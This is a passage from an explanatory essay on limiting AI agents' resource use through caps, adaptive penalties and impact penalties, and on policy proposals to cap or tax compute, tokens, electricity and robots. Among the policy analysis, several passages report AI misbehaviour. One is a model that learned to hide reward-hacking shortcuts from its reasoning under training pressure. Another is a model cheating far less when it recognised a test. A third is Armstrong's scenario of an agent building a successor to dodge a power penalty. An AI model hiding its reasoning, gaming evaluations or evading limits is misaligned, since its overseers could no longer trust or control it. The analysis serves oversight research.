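Penalties on every unit of cost also transfer badly from one task to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight penalty weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, on five simulated tasks. The highest weight at which agents kept over 75% of their unpenalised score was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

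### Penalties that adjust during training

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty can let the training process find it. The usual framework is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step and each step brings some reward and some cost. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, J, among those that keep the expected total cost, C, at or below a limit d. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to solve such a problem, which is to choose the policy that maximises

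J − λ(C − d)

while adjusting λ to minimise it. In practice, λ tends to rise while the agent exceeds the limit and fall while it stays below. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, an early example, let the policy adapt quickly and raised λ slowly until the agent met the limit.

In the steep-harm example, suppose the limit is 20 units, λ starts at zero, and after each round λ rises by half a point for every unit over the limit. The agent takes 100 units, then 60, 40, 30 and 25, approaching 20 as λ approaches 80. If the designer doubles every score, λ settles at 160 and the agent still ends up at 20. Baumol and Oates proposed much the same procedure for a pollution charge, but a simulated agent can go through thousands of rounds before anyone uses it.

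The method works less well when every unit is worth the same. If 100 units are available and each is worth 10 points, the agent takes all of them while λ is below 10 and none while it is above. λ hovers around 10, and the agent takes all 100 units about a fifth of the time. Its average use is 20, which meets a limit on expected cost but would not prevent a catastrophe caused by using more than 50 units at once. Ramirez and colleagues found that the plain method also fails to settle in their sine and cosine problem, but a version that damps the changes in λ reached the right answer at every limit they tried.

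Some designers want to limit average use. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to keep its average answer length within a token budget, so that it can write more for an olympiad problem than for simple arithmetic. An average limit also suits an electricity bill, since low use on one day can offset high use on another. It is unsuitable near a dangerous threshold, because a single spike could cross the threshold while the average stays within the limit.

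### How trained agents performed

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and adjusted penalties on a simple classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the other six pushed it to 75% or higher. With an adjusted penalty, 15 of 20 adjustment speeds hit the target. The classifier was then right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

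Chen and colleagues also trained controllers that learned from experience instead of calculating each action from a model. After three million steps, discomfort averaged 21.2 thousandths per step with a fixed penalty and 1.6 with an adjusted one. A third version had a filter that predicted whether an action would break the limit and, if so, replaced it with the nearest permitted action. Its discomfort was only 0.13. The filter kept discomfort low from the beginning of training, when the other two controllers had about 150 times as much. Later, though, the filtered controller began to waste energy, and Chen and colleagues could not identify why. Its total loss was 57.2, compared with 47.1 for the fixed penalty and 28.0 for the adjusted one. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

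An adjusted penalty can also fail badly. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares one with an override that steps in when it predicts a violation. By design, the override had no violations. Under the adjusted penalty, the best saved version of each agent had a violation rate of about 8% with a simulated pendulum and 35% with a simulated quadrotor drone. By the end of training, the rates rose to about 43% and 59%, although the pendulum results varied enormously between runs.

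Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a limit on an AI agent's resource use, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They gave language-model agents a budget of steps, tokens or API calls (requests to other software) for tasks such as managing a user's apps. The agents saw their remaining budget at every turn, but before training, the larger model still finished within its token budget less than half the time.

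Lamb and colleagues then trained agents with ten reward rules that took account of the budget. The table lists six of them and shows how far each fell, on average, below the best rule at each budget in success within budget.

| What happens when an agent exceeds its budget in training | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The run stops | 7.56 |
| The run continues but earns nothing | 3.33 |
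| The run earns −1, even if the agent completes the task | 6.00 |
| The agent pays a penalty that grows with the excess | 14.01 |
| The agent pays an adjusted penalty for any excess | 7.46 |
| The agent pays both an adjusted penalty and one that grows with the excess | 2.92 |

The fixed score of −1 generally produced the best compliance, but agents completed fewer tasks within budget than under the milder rule of earning nothing. Lamb and colleagues suggest the penalty may have made agents hesitant near the limit. Stopping each run at the budget also did worse than letting it continue unrewarded, which suggests agents learn something useful from overspending. Most of the comparisons use a single training run, so small differences between rules may not be meaningful. None of the rules ensured full compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

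### Penalties on side effects and power

All these methods require the designer to name the resource in advance. An agent might find a use for something that nobody thought to list, so some researchers have proposed penalising changes in what the agent is able to do. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced one such method, attainable utility preservation, in 2019. The designer picks several auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each possible action, the method estimates how well the agent could pursue each goal after taking the action and how well it could do so after doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to the absolute differences:

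score = reward − λ × average change in attainable scores

For example, suppose an agent that does nothing could still score 50, 40 and 30 on three auxiliary goals. Taking over an idle data centre would raise these scores to 90, 80 and 70. The average change is 40 points, so if λ is 0.5, the penalty is 20 points, and the agent takes the data centre only if this adds more than 20 points to its score on the main task. The penalty applies without anyone having to list data centres in advance, because extra computing capacity helps with almost any goal. It also applies when the agent loses abilities, which discourages it from breaking things it might have needed. In small grid worlds, agents trained this way avoided damaging side effects even when the auxiliary goals were random.

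The designer still has to choose λ, and doubling the main reward still halves the penalty's effect. In 2020, the researcher Stuart Armstrong described another weakness. An agent could build a second agent to act for it and then limit its own abilities so that its attainable scores barely changed. It would incur almost no penalty for gaining power, even though the two agents together could do far more than before.

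### When the measure and the resource diverge

Caps and penalties both act on a measured quantity, which may not match what the designer cares about, as in Armstrong's loophole. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained under step budgets made about 1.9 API calls per step when the budget was 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when it was 32. They were following the prompt's advice to combine calls, which was a sensible way to save steps. But if the designer had used steps to estimate the load on other companies' servers, the limit would have restrained that load less than it appeared to.

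Caps and penalties work differently if an agent can hide part of what it takes. In the steep-harm example, suppose the agent can hide 10 units. Under a cap of 20, it takes 30 units, of which 20 are recorded. Under a penalty of 80 points per unit, it avoids the penalty on 10 units but still takes only 20 in total, because any further unit would be recorded and the 80-point penalty would exceed what that unit adds to its score. For the same reason, a landing fee can limit a fishing fleet's catch even if boats land part of it illegally. If the agent can hide any amount, both rules fail and it takes 100 units.

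Training can also weaken the measure itself. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a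 model writes in its reasoning.

Designers should not base a resource penalty on what an agent says it holds, because an agent that learns to stop mentioning a rented server would score as well as one that gives the server up. They can still read the agent's reasoning for signs that it plans to acquire more resources, but they should not let what they see there affect the training score.

Google's result doesn't show that every penalty on resource use would fail in this way. An electricity meter records a data centre's consumption whatever the agent writes, so the agent could not reduce a penalty based on the meter by staying silent. The result also isn't evidence for caps over penalties, since a cap on how often a model may mention shortcuts would create the same pressure not to mention them.

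### What counts as an agent's holdings

A limit on each copy of an agent may not limit the group. Suppose five copies pursue the same goal, and the marginal value of a unit, in points, is 100 minus their total use. If each copy has its own cap of 20 units, together they can take 100, the point at which more units add nothing. A flat penalty of 80 points per unit would still hold the group to 20 units, because beyond that, another unit would add less than 80 points to the shared goal whichever copy took it. The designer can fix the problem with the cap by applying it to the copies' combined use.

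The limit must also cover what the agent's delegates use. An agent could hire a contractor, instruct another company's agent, or build a new system that has no cap or penalty of its own. It is therefore better to count everything whose use the agent can direct, including what others acquire on its instructions, than to go by legal ownership.

The same test applies to rented capacity. An agent that owns no chips could rent 10,000 for a day, which may be long enough to do something dangerous. It could also reserve capacity for later, or save money to buy a large amount of capacity at once. A limit on the chips in use today would not cover either, so the designer may need separate limits on reservations and spending.

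Finally, whoever sets the limit must specify whether it applies to a stock (what the agent holds at one time) or a flow (what it acquires or uses over a period). If an agent may acquire 20 chips a year and none wear out, it can have 200 after ten years. If it may store no more than 20 tonnes of fuel but can refill the tank every day, it can burn 7,300 tonnes a year. Durable things such as chips and mining sites need a limit on the stock, while fuel, water and electricity need a limit on the flow. Chips need both limits if the danger comes from a single large training run as well as long-term accumulation.

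### Limits outside the agent

Training an agent under a cap rewards it for staying within the limit but doesn't make exceeding the limit impossible, and the agent may behave differently in a new situation. Ramirez and colleagues note that a model that meets a requirement on its training data may not meet it on new data. Lamb and colleagues make a related point about agents whose training runs were cut off at the budget. Every run stayed within budget only because of the cutoff, so the runs gave no evidence that the agents would stop without it.

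Testing may not settle the question either. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The findings come from a single test environment, and the post describes them as very tentative. If the pattern is general, though, an agent could respect a resource limit much more reliably in tests than in ordinary use.

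A limit enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. A cloud provider can refuse to start another server, a bank can decline a payment, and a circuit breaker can cut the power. Such a limit restricts only the resources it covers, so an agent with a second cloud account can get around a cutoff on the first. It also needs a fallback for emergencies, such as a person who can approve more resources.

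An outside charge is less dependable than a cutoff, because it restrains an agent only if spending money lowers its score or uses up a budget. If an agent has $1,600 to spend and no other use for the money, a charge of $80 per unit acts as a cap of 20 units. If the developer pays all the agent's bills and the agent's objective doesn't include them, the charge has no direct effect on the agent, although the developer may step in when the bill arrives.

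Designers can combine the two kinds of limit by training the agent to stop at, say, 18 units and setting an outside cutoff at 20. If the agent keeps reaching the cutoff, they know that the trained limit isn't working in ordinary use. But if no one else controls the supply, as might be true of an agent mining an asteroid, the trained limit may be the only one.

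## Testing proposals to cap or tax AI compute, energy and robots

Governments control much of what AI uses on Earth, including chips, electricity and factory sites, though none controls the metal in an asteroid. Recent proposals would cap or tax computing operations, training runs, tokens, power and robots. Testing each proposal means asking what the rule measures, which harm it should reduce, whether value or harm has the steeper slope, who loses if the rule-maker makes a mistake, and how anyone would notice the mistake.

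### Raising money or restraining use

The tax rate that raises the most money is rarely the rate that best limits harm. In the running example, where marginal value is 100 − q, a charge of $50 per unit raises the most money, $2,500. If harm is steep, the best charge is $80. Charging $50 instead would collect $900 more, but the taker would use 50 units rather than 20, turning a net gain of $800 into a net loss of $1,000. If harm is gentle, the best charge is $36, so $50 is too high.

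*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a token tax mainly to raise money. The tax would add a percentage to the bill, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would yield 10 cents. It is meant to replace revenue governments would lose if AI displaced workers, and to let countries without AI companies collect tax when their residents use AI. Inelastic demand would help, because people would keep buying tokens and paying the tax.

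The same design would do little to slow job losses. Irwin, Wu and Barez exempt tokens that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would therefore be exempt from the tax that someone chatting with an AI at home would pay.

Growiec and colleagues doubt that a token tax would work for long. In their model, AI software eventually becomes abundant and the machines that run it become the bottleneck. The owners of compute and robots then collect nearly all income, while AI software's share falls towards zero. Taxing compute and robots, or selling permits to build them, could still raise revenue.

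The economist Brian Albrecht takes the opposite view in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). Computing is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else, so a tax on it raises costs throughout the economy. A standard result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees is that governments should tax what consumers buy rather than such inputs. Albrecht adds that data centres can move abroad, so workers would bear much of the tax through lower wages. Growiec and colleagues accept that capital is mobile and think taxing it would often require international cooperation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether states can cooperate.

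Albrecht's objections are strongest against a compute tax meant to raise money. The Diamond–Mirrlees result assumes that using the input does not harm outsiders, but people who want a tax to restrain use believe that it does. Albrecht agrees that a compute tax would slow automation, and the economist Simon Johnson considers that a sensible use for the tax.

Albrecht also suggests that computing may benefit outsiders, for example when experience with one generation of chips makes the next cheaper for everyone. Such benefits lower marginal harm but need not change its slope. If each unit gave others $12 of benefits in the steep-harm example, marginal harm would be 8 + 3q. The best quantity would rise from 20 to 23 units and the best charge would fall from $80 to $77, but the cap's advantage over the charge would stay the same. If the benefits were large enough, a subsidy would be better than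 either rule.

The AI companies' own proposals aim mostly to raise revenue. In *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*, Small (2026) describes an OpenAI plan to tax AI and create a national fund that AI companies would partly finance. Anthropic proposes levies on AI use only if unemployment rises above its historical peaks, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*.

Bornstein and Bedi describe a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data-centre electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce carbon emissions and air pollution. A charge usually suits a harm that builds up slowly, as carbon dioxide does, and electricity is easy to meter. But Bornstein and Bedi point out that data centres running on coal and on hydropower would be taxed at the same rate. A charge on emissions would avoid this problem.

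### Caps on robots, training and everyday use

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is one of the most detailed proposals for a cap. Staff at the project, a forecasting group, present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China put AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and they confine AI-run industry to monitored zones. They also limit the production of compute and robots to fourfold growth a year. Companies buy tradable permits at auction, and the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips (an Nvidia processor from 2022). A permit for one robot costs about $200,000 that year.

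One purpose is to stop either the United States or China from outgrowing the other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, America would have grown about nine times as much as China and could easily crush it. This kind of harm rises steeply near the point where one side can overpower the other, which favours a cap. Equal growth limits also keep the ratio between the two economies stable if both grow at the limit.

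At today's pace, however, a fourfold annual limit on compute growth would have no effect. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the scenario, the cap binds because AI has greatly sped up production by then. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe the limit as one doubling of growth a year. If that limit applied to compute, it would already bind.

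The permit price can also be used to estimate the cost of setting the cap at the wrong level. At $200,000 each, all 80 million robot permits would be worth $16 trillion, about half of current annual US GDP. If the cap were 1% too low, users would go without 800,000 robots and lose at least $160 billion of value, before counting any harm avoided. Windfall Trust reports that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that AI will spread so quickly or that permit revenue could pay for the planned welfare spending. If Krier is right, permits would be much cheaper and the dividend smaller.

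Krier also considers central control of compute too heavy-handed for experimentation. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that open research and wide deployment would let many more people learn from the evidence than today's secretive labs do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each government would see the other's computing but gives almost no procedure for deciding which uses to allow, a question that a limit on the number of chips does not settle.

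The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and restrict some AI research. The cap is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would begin at some level of capability, so the case for it depends on how well anyone knows which training runs would reach that level. A limit set too low would deprive people of the benefits of larger models.

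Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes capping the total compute for high-stakes training runs and letting developers trade permits. An independent evaluation would determine how many permits a developer needs per unit of compute. For example, a developer with strong safeguards might need half a permit per unit and a careless one might need two, so 100 permits would cover 200 units for the first and 50 for the second.

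This addresses a weakness of ordinary permits, which treat every unit as equally harmful. But it makes the cap depend on the evaluators' ratings. If they rate a developer at one half when the rating should be one, the developer can train with twice as much compute as it should, and the permit price will not reveal the mistake. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, which could make the ratings too low.

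Bornstein and Bedi would exempt training and cap the power that companies use to run models for customers. They want to reduce emissions and give small, efficient companies spare permits to sell. Each company would get free permits equal to its number of computing operations multiplied by a benchmark for power per operation and an adjustment factor. A company that doubled its computing would get twice as many permits, so the total number of permits is not really fixed.

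Their proof that the system reduces computing leaves this out. In their model, a company performs x operations, pays a for each one and trades permits at a price b per operation. The benefit of more computing diminishes at a rate that depends on a parameter k. The company's best choice is:

without permits: x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

with permits: x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The second number is always smaller, but only because of the price b, and a tax of b per operation would have the same effect. The proof also treats the company's free permits as fixed. If the company instead received 0.9 of a free permit for each operation, in line with benchmarks set at 90% of average efficiency, another operation would cost it only a + 0.1b. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, computing falls from 10 to 5 if free permits are fixed, but only to about 8.8 if they grow with use. A company more efficient than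 the benchmark could receive more than one permit per operation, which would give it a reason to compute more.

Carbon markets often base free permits on a company's past output, which would delay this reward but not remove it. A plain charge on emissions would be simpler.

### Sudden and smooth harms

Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes combining caps and taxes. Each AI company would have a hard annual cap on the compute it uses for research and development. Below the cap, it would pay a tax whose rate rises with use, and small developers would pay nothing. A separate cap would limit any single training run, so that a company could not use its whole allowance on one model. Calero focuses on research and development compute because most algorithmic progress comes from it. Final training runs use only about a tenth of that compute, though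 this estimate is based mostly on one company in one year.

The hard caps are for harms that could appear suddenly, such as an AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. The tax is for harms that grow smoothly as AI improves and society struggles to keep up. For unemployment, Calero suggests a tax on deployed AI that rises with the system's capability, on the tentative assumption that more capable systems replace more workers.

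A cap can work better than a tax even for a smooth harm if marginal harm rises steeply, so matching caps to sudden harms and taxes to smooth ones is useful only as a first guess. In the steep-harm example, marginal harm rises in a straight line without any jump, and a cap still beats a flat charge by $100. Job losses could follow the same pattern if retraining courses have room for the first thousand people who lose their jobs but are full by the time the next hundred thousand apply.

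Even if a catastrophe would begin suddenly at some level of AI resource use, a charge can do better on average than a cap when nobody knows what that level is.

The form of the tax also matters, because a tax rate that rises with use can track steeply rising harm. Suppose the steep-harm example, with its charge of 20 + 3q dollars, also includes a catastrophe at 50 units, and the rule-maker sets a hard cap there. The charge is already $170 at the fiftieth unit, so the cap restricts use only if the first unit becomes worth more than $220, over twice the expected $100. In Calero's scheme, the tax could similarly limit ordinary use, while the cap would apply only if use became unexpectedly valuable. This requires the tax rate to match the harm from each extra unit, which is hard to estimate for research compute.

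Calero points out an exception that may be important. Taxes leave a resource with whoever will pay the most for it, and the highest bidders may also be the most dangerous users. A company whose AI had begun to speed up its own research would value extra research compute very highly, just when that compute carried the most risk. This positive covariance between value and harm favours a cap even when harm rises smoothly with use.

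Calero also doubts that tradable permits suit AI, because an operation at a leading lab can do much more harm than one at a start-up. Christoph's risk ratings are meant to solve that problem. Calero instead proposes a cap for each company, which would be raised for companies with an approved safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). Both approaches give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety, and both depend on the quality of the review.

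### How progress weakens fixed rules

A cap or charge on compute becomes looser as each unit of compute produces more. Suppose that harm depends on the number of tokens, and that a better algorithm raises the tokens from each unit of compute from one to two. As before, the marginal value of compute changes from 100 − q to 200 − 4q. The ideal number of tokens is still 20 if harm is steep and 64 if it is gentle. The table shows what happens if the rule-maker keeps the old rule.

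| Rule from before the improvement | Tokens with steep harm | Welfare with steep harm | Tokens with gentle harm | Welfare with gentle harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute | 40 | $0 | 100 | $1,750 |
| Charge per unit of compute | 60 | −$2,400 | 82 | $2,357.50 |
| Charge per token | 20 | $800 | 64 | $2,560 |

If harm rises steeply with use, the outdated cap eliminates the whole gain, but the outdated charge does far worse. If harm rises slowly, the cap does worse than the charge because it no longer limits use at all. The regulator would have to halve the cap or double the charge on compute to restore the ideal result.

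Only the rule on tokens needs no correction, because the example assumes that tokens do the harm. In practice, a better model can also do more with each token. A percentage tax on tokens has another weakness if it is meant to restrain use, because the tax shrinks as the price falls. If the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to $1, a 10% tax would fall from $1 to 10 cents.

Compute is already becoming more productive. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. If total computing power grew about 2.5-fold, as chip sales did, each unit of it could run nearly twice as many agents as a year earlier. Epoch expects growth in capacity to slow, but a cap that counted only raw computing power would still let the number of agents grow much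 faster than the cap's stated rate.

A fixed charge also limits use less when people become willing to pay more. Suppose marginal harm rises steeply with use, and marginal value rises by $20 a year. Under a charge of $80, use rises from 20 units to 40 and then 60, although the ideal quantity rises only from 20 to 25 and then 30. A cap of 20 units is 10 units too low after two years. Calero sees an advantage in a tax letting use rise, because pressure builds up under a fixed cap.

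While a cap holds back training, chips and algorithms keep improving, so the gap widens between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. This gap is known as an overhang. When the cap ends, capabilities may jump. Calero argues that a six-month pause could therefore leave people with no more time to prepare at the dangerous stage, or even slightly less. An overhang also makes a cap harder to enforce, since more companies and countries can afford to break it and each would gain more by doing so. Calero prefers limits that rise slowly and stay in force through the dangerous period.

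Plan A allows compute to grow quickly while holding back algorithms. According to Windfall Trust, the researcher Tom Davidson calls the result "dry tinder" because a collapse of the agreement could set off much faster progress than if there had never been an agreement. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, which they think could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

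Another participant objects that limits on large data centres will fail if someone publishes an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and favours also restricting the spread of research. The reply is that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A third participant estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make such a breakthrough less likely. Whether any cap on compute would work depends on that figure, which is only a guess.

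Alexander accepts that advances in chips and algorithms will eventually make the agreement ineffective, and therefore wants it to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The draft ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations has the same problem. If training became twice as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about 10²³ in a little over three years to keep the permitted capability from rising.

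### Limiting capability directly

A limit on what models can do would not loosen as compute became more productive. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions.

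Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions.

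If so, a perplexity limit would also weaken, because a lab could make a model much better at planning or hacking without making it better at predicting text. Regulators would see a stable number while the abilities that worried them kept growing. They could test those abilities separately, but then they might as well include the tests in the limit. A group of measures would be harder to game than any single one, though the labs would have to agree on how to weight them.

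### Moving away, splitting up and misreporting

A company can avoid a national rule by moving its computing abroad. In the running example, suppose moving costs an extra $30 per unit. Under a cap of 20, the company uses 20 units at home and another 50 abroad, because the seventieth unit is worth $30. Under a charge of $80, it uses all 70 units abroad and avoids the charge. If the harm is global, as with carbon emissions or a dangerous model, both rules fail equally because the company uses 70 units in either case.

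Bornstein and Bedi use the term "AI leakage" for companies moving their computing abroad to avoid a cap. They propose giving companies free permits so that they have less reason to leave. This keeps existing computing in the country. To keep new computing there too, the number of free permits has to grow with use, and then the cap no longer limits total computing.

A token tax handles this better, because the customer's country collects it wherever the data centre is. But a large customer can avoid it by running a freely downloadable model on its own chips. Calero notes that companies will switch to such models if a tax on deployment rises too high. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest an international register of advanced chips to find companies that do this. They also fear that the United States could retaliate against countries that tax its AI companies, as it threatened to do over digital services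 taxes, so they suggest that groups of countries act together.

Plan A tries to prevent relocation by controlling the supply of chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Its planners think inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would take more than a decade to become decisive. Ordinary computers could also be used to get around the controls. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would consider requiring permits for consumer hardware, or redesigning it so it can't be used to train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

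Companies can also evade a cap by splitting up. If each company is allowed 20 units, one that divides in two can use 40. Calero's research caps would therefore have to count related companies together. Splitting up doesn't get around a national total with tradable permits or a flat charge, but it can get around exemptions for small companies, including the revenue threshold in the token tax. Developers could similarly divide a training run into pieces that each fall below Christoph's threshold for high-stakes runs.

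Companies could also exploit how the rules define computing. Albrecht asks whether a chip that renders a video game should count as taxable computing. A narrow definition would let companies avoid the tax by relabeling what they do, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Calero's plan depends on distinguishing research from customer use, but the same chips do both. Inspectors could subtract customer use from a company's total computing and treat the remainder as research, but a dishonest company might report research as customer use. The separate cap on training runs helps because one huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

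Tokens are difficult to audit because only the AI company can see how a model produced them, including any hidden reasoning. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose three stages. Cloud providers would first try to verify the token count from outside. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on the average for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The researchers acknowledge that the first two methods don't yet work reliably, so auditors would currently need the third. The standard amount would also do less to limit token use, because the company would pay the same for every request, however long the answer.

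Christoph would rely on random audits and rising penalties. To deter a company that cares only about money, the expected penalty must exceed the cost of complying. If auditors check one run in ten and always detect cheating in the runs they check, the penalty for using a unit without a permit must be more than ten times the permit price.

Such penalties arrive late, and a tax bill may too. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that it will be bankrupt, or out of the government's reach, by the time an $80 charge falls due. It will then treat the charge as $40, and in the steep-harm example it will use 60 units instead of 20. No later payment can make up for a catastrophe in the meantime. Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in Plan A's permits because companies must buy them before they build anything. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that a developer would pay before releasing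 a model and get back with interest if the model causes no safety problems for a set time. Near a dangerous threshold, though, the rule-maker needs a way to stop the run itself, for example by controlling access to the chips.

### When countries choose separately

States may fail to agree on a common rule and each choose their own. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the original analysis to several governments whose pollution affects one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each government does best to compare the slopes of its own marginal costs and marginal benefits, as it would if it were the only one, and doesn't need to match its neighbours' choice.

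A country's best choice can be wrong for the world because it ignores the harm it does abroad. Suppose each extra unit of resource use lowers marginal value in one country by $1 and raises marginal harm by $1.50, half of it at home and half abroad. The country compares the $1 fall in value with the $0.75 rise in harm at home and chooses a charge. A government that counted everyone's losses would compare $1 with $1.50 and choose a cap. The country would also set its charge too low, since it leaves out the harm abroad.

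Uncertainty about the value of AI compute is probably not independent across countries. A new algorithm can raise that value in every country within weeks, so countries that charge for compute would all increase their use at the same time. If the harm depends on the world total, this strengthens the case for caps.

The table compares the main proposals. The entries on slopes are judgements, since nobody has measured the slopes for any of these rules.

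| Proposal | What it measures | Main aim | Steeper slope | Who loses from an error | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A permits | Robots and compute produced | Slower AI progress and a balance between rivals | Harm, near the point of dominance | Users if the cap is too low, everyone if it is too high | Permits cost almost nothing, or inspectors can't account for chips |
| Ban on large training runs | Operations per run | No superintelligence | Harm, if the dangerous level is roughly known | People who would benefit from larger models if the limit is too low, everyone if it is too high | Permitted runs match the abilities of banned ones |
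| Inference permits | Power used to serve customers | Lower emissions and more competition | Value | The public, through extra emissions | Free permits and total computing rise together |
| Risk-weighted permits | Training compute, adjusted for risk | Safer advanced models | Harm, near a known danger level | Everyone, if ratings are too generous | Models with good ratings cause serious incidents |
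| Token tax | Tokens billed to consumers | Revenue | Value, for the market as a whole | Consumers if the rate is too high, the treasury if it is too low | Revenue falls while AI use grows |
| Compute tax | Chips or computing time | Revenue or slower automation | Unclear | Every industry that uses computing if the rate is too high | Data centres move abroad or relabel their work |
| Electricity tax | Kilowatt-hours | Lower emissions | Value | Data centres with clean power | Computing moves to countries with dirtier power |
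| Research cap with a rising tax | Research compute per company | Time to prepare for both sudden and gradual harms | Harm near the cap, unclear below it | Developers if the rule is too strict, everyone if it is too loose | Reported customer use grows faster than sales |
| Perplexity limit | Accuracy in predicting text | Slower growth in capability | Harm, if text prediction tracks danger | Everyone, if it doesn't | Other abilities improve while perplexity stays the same |
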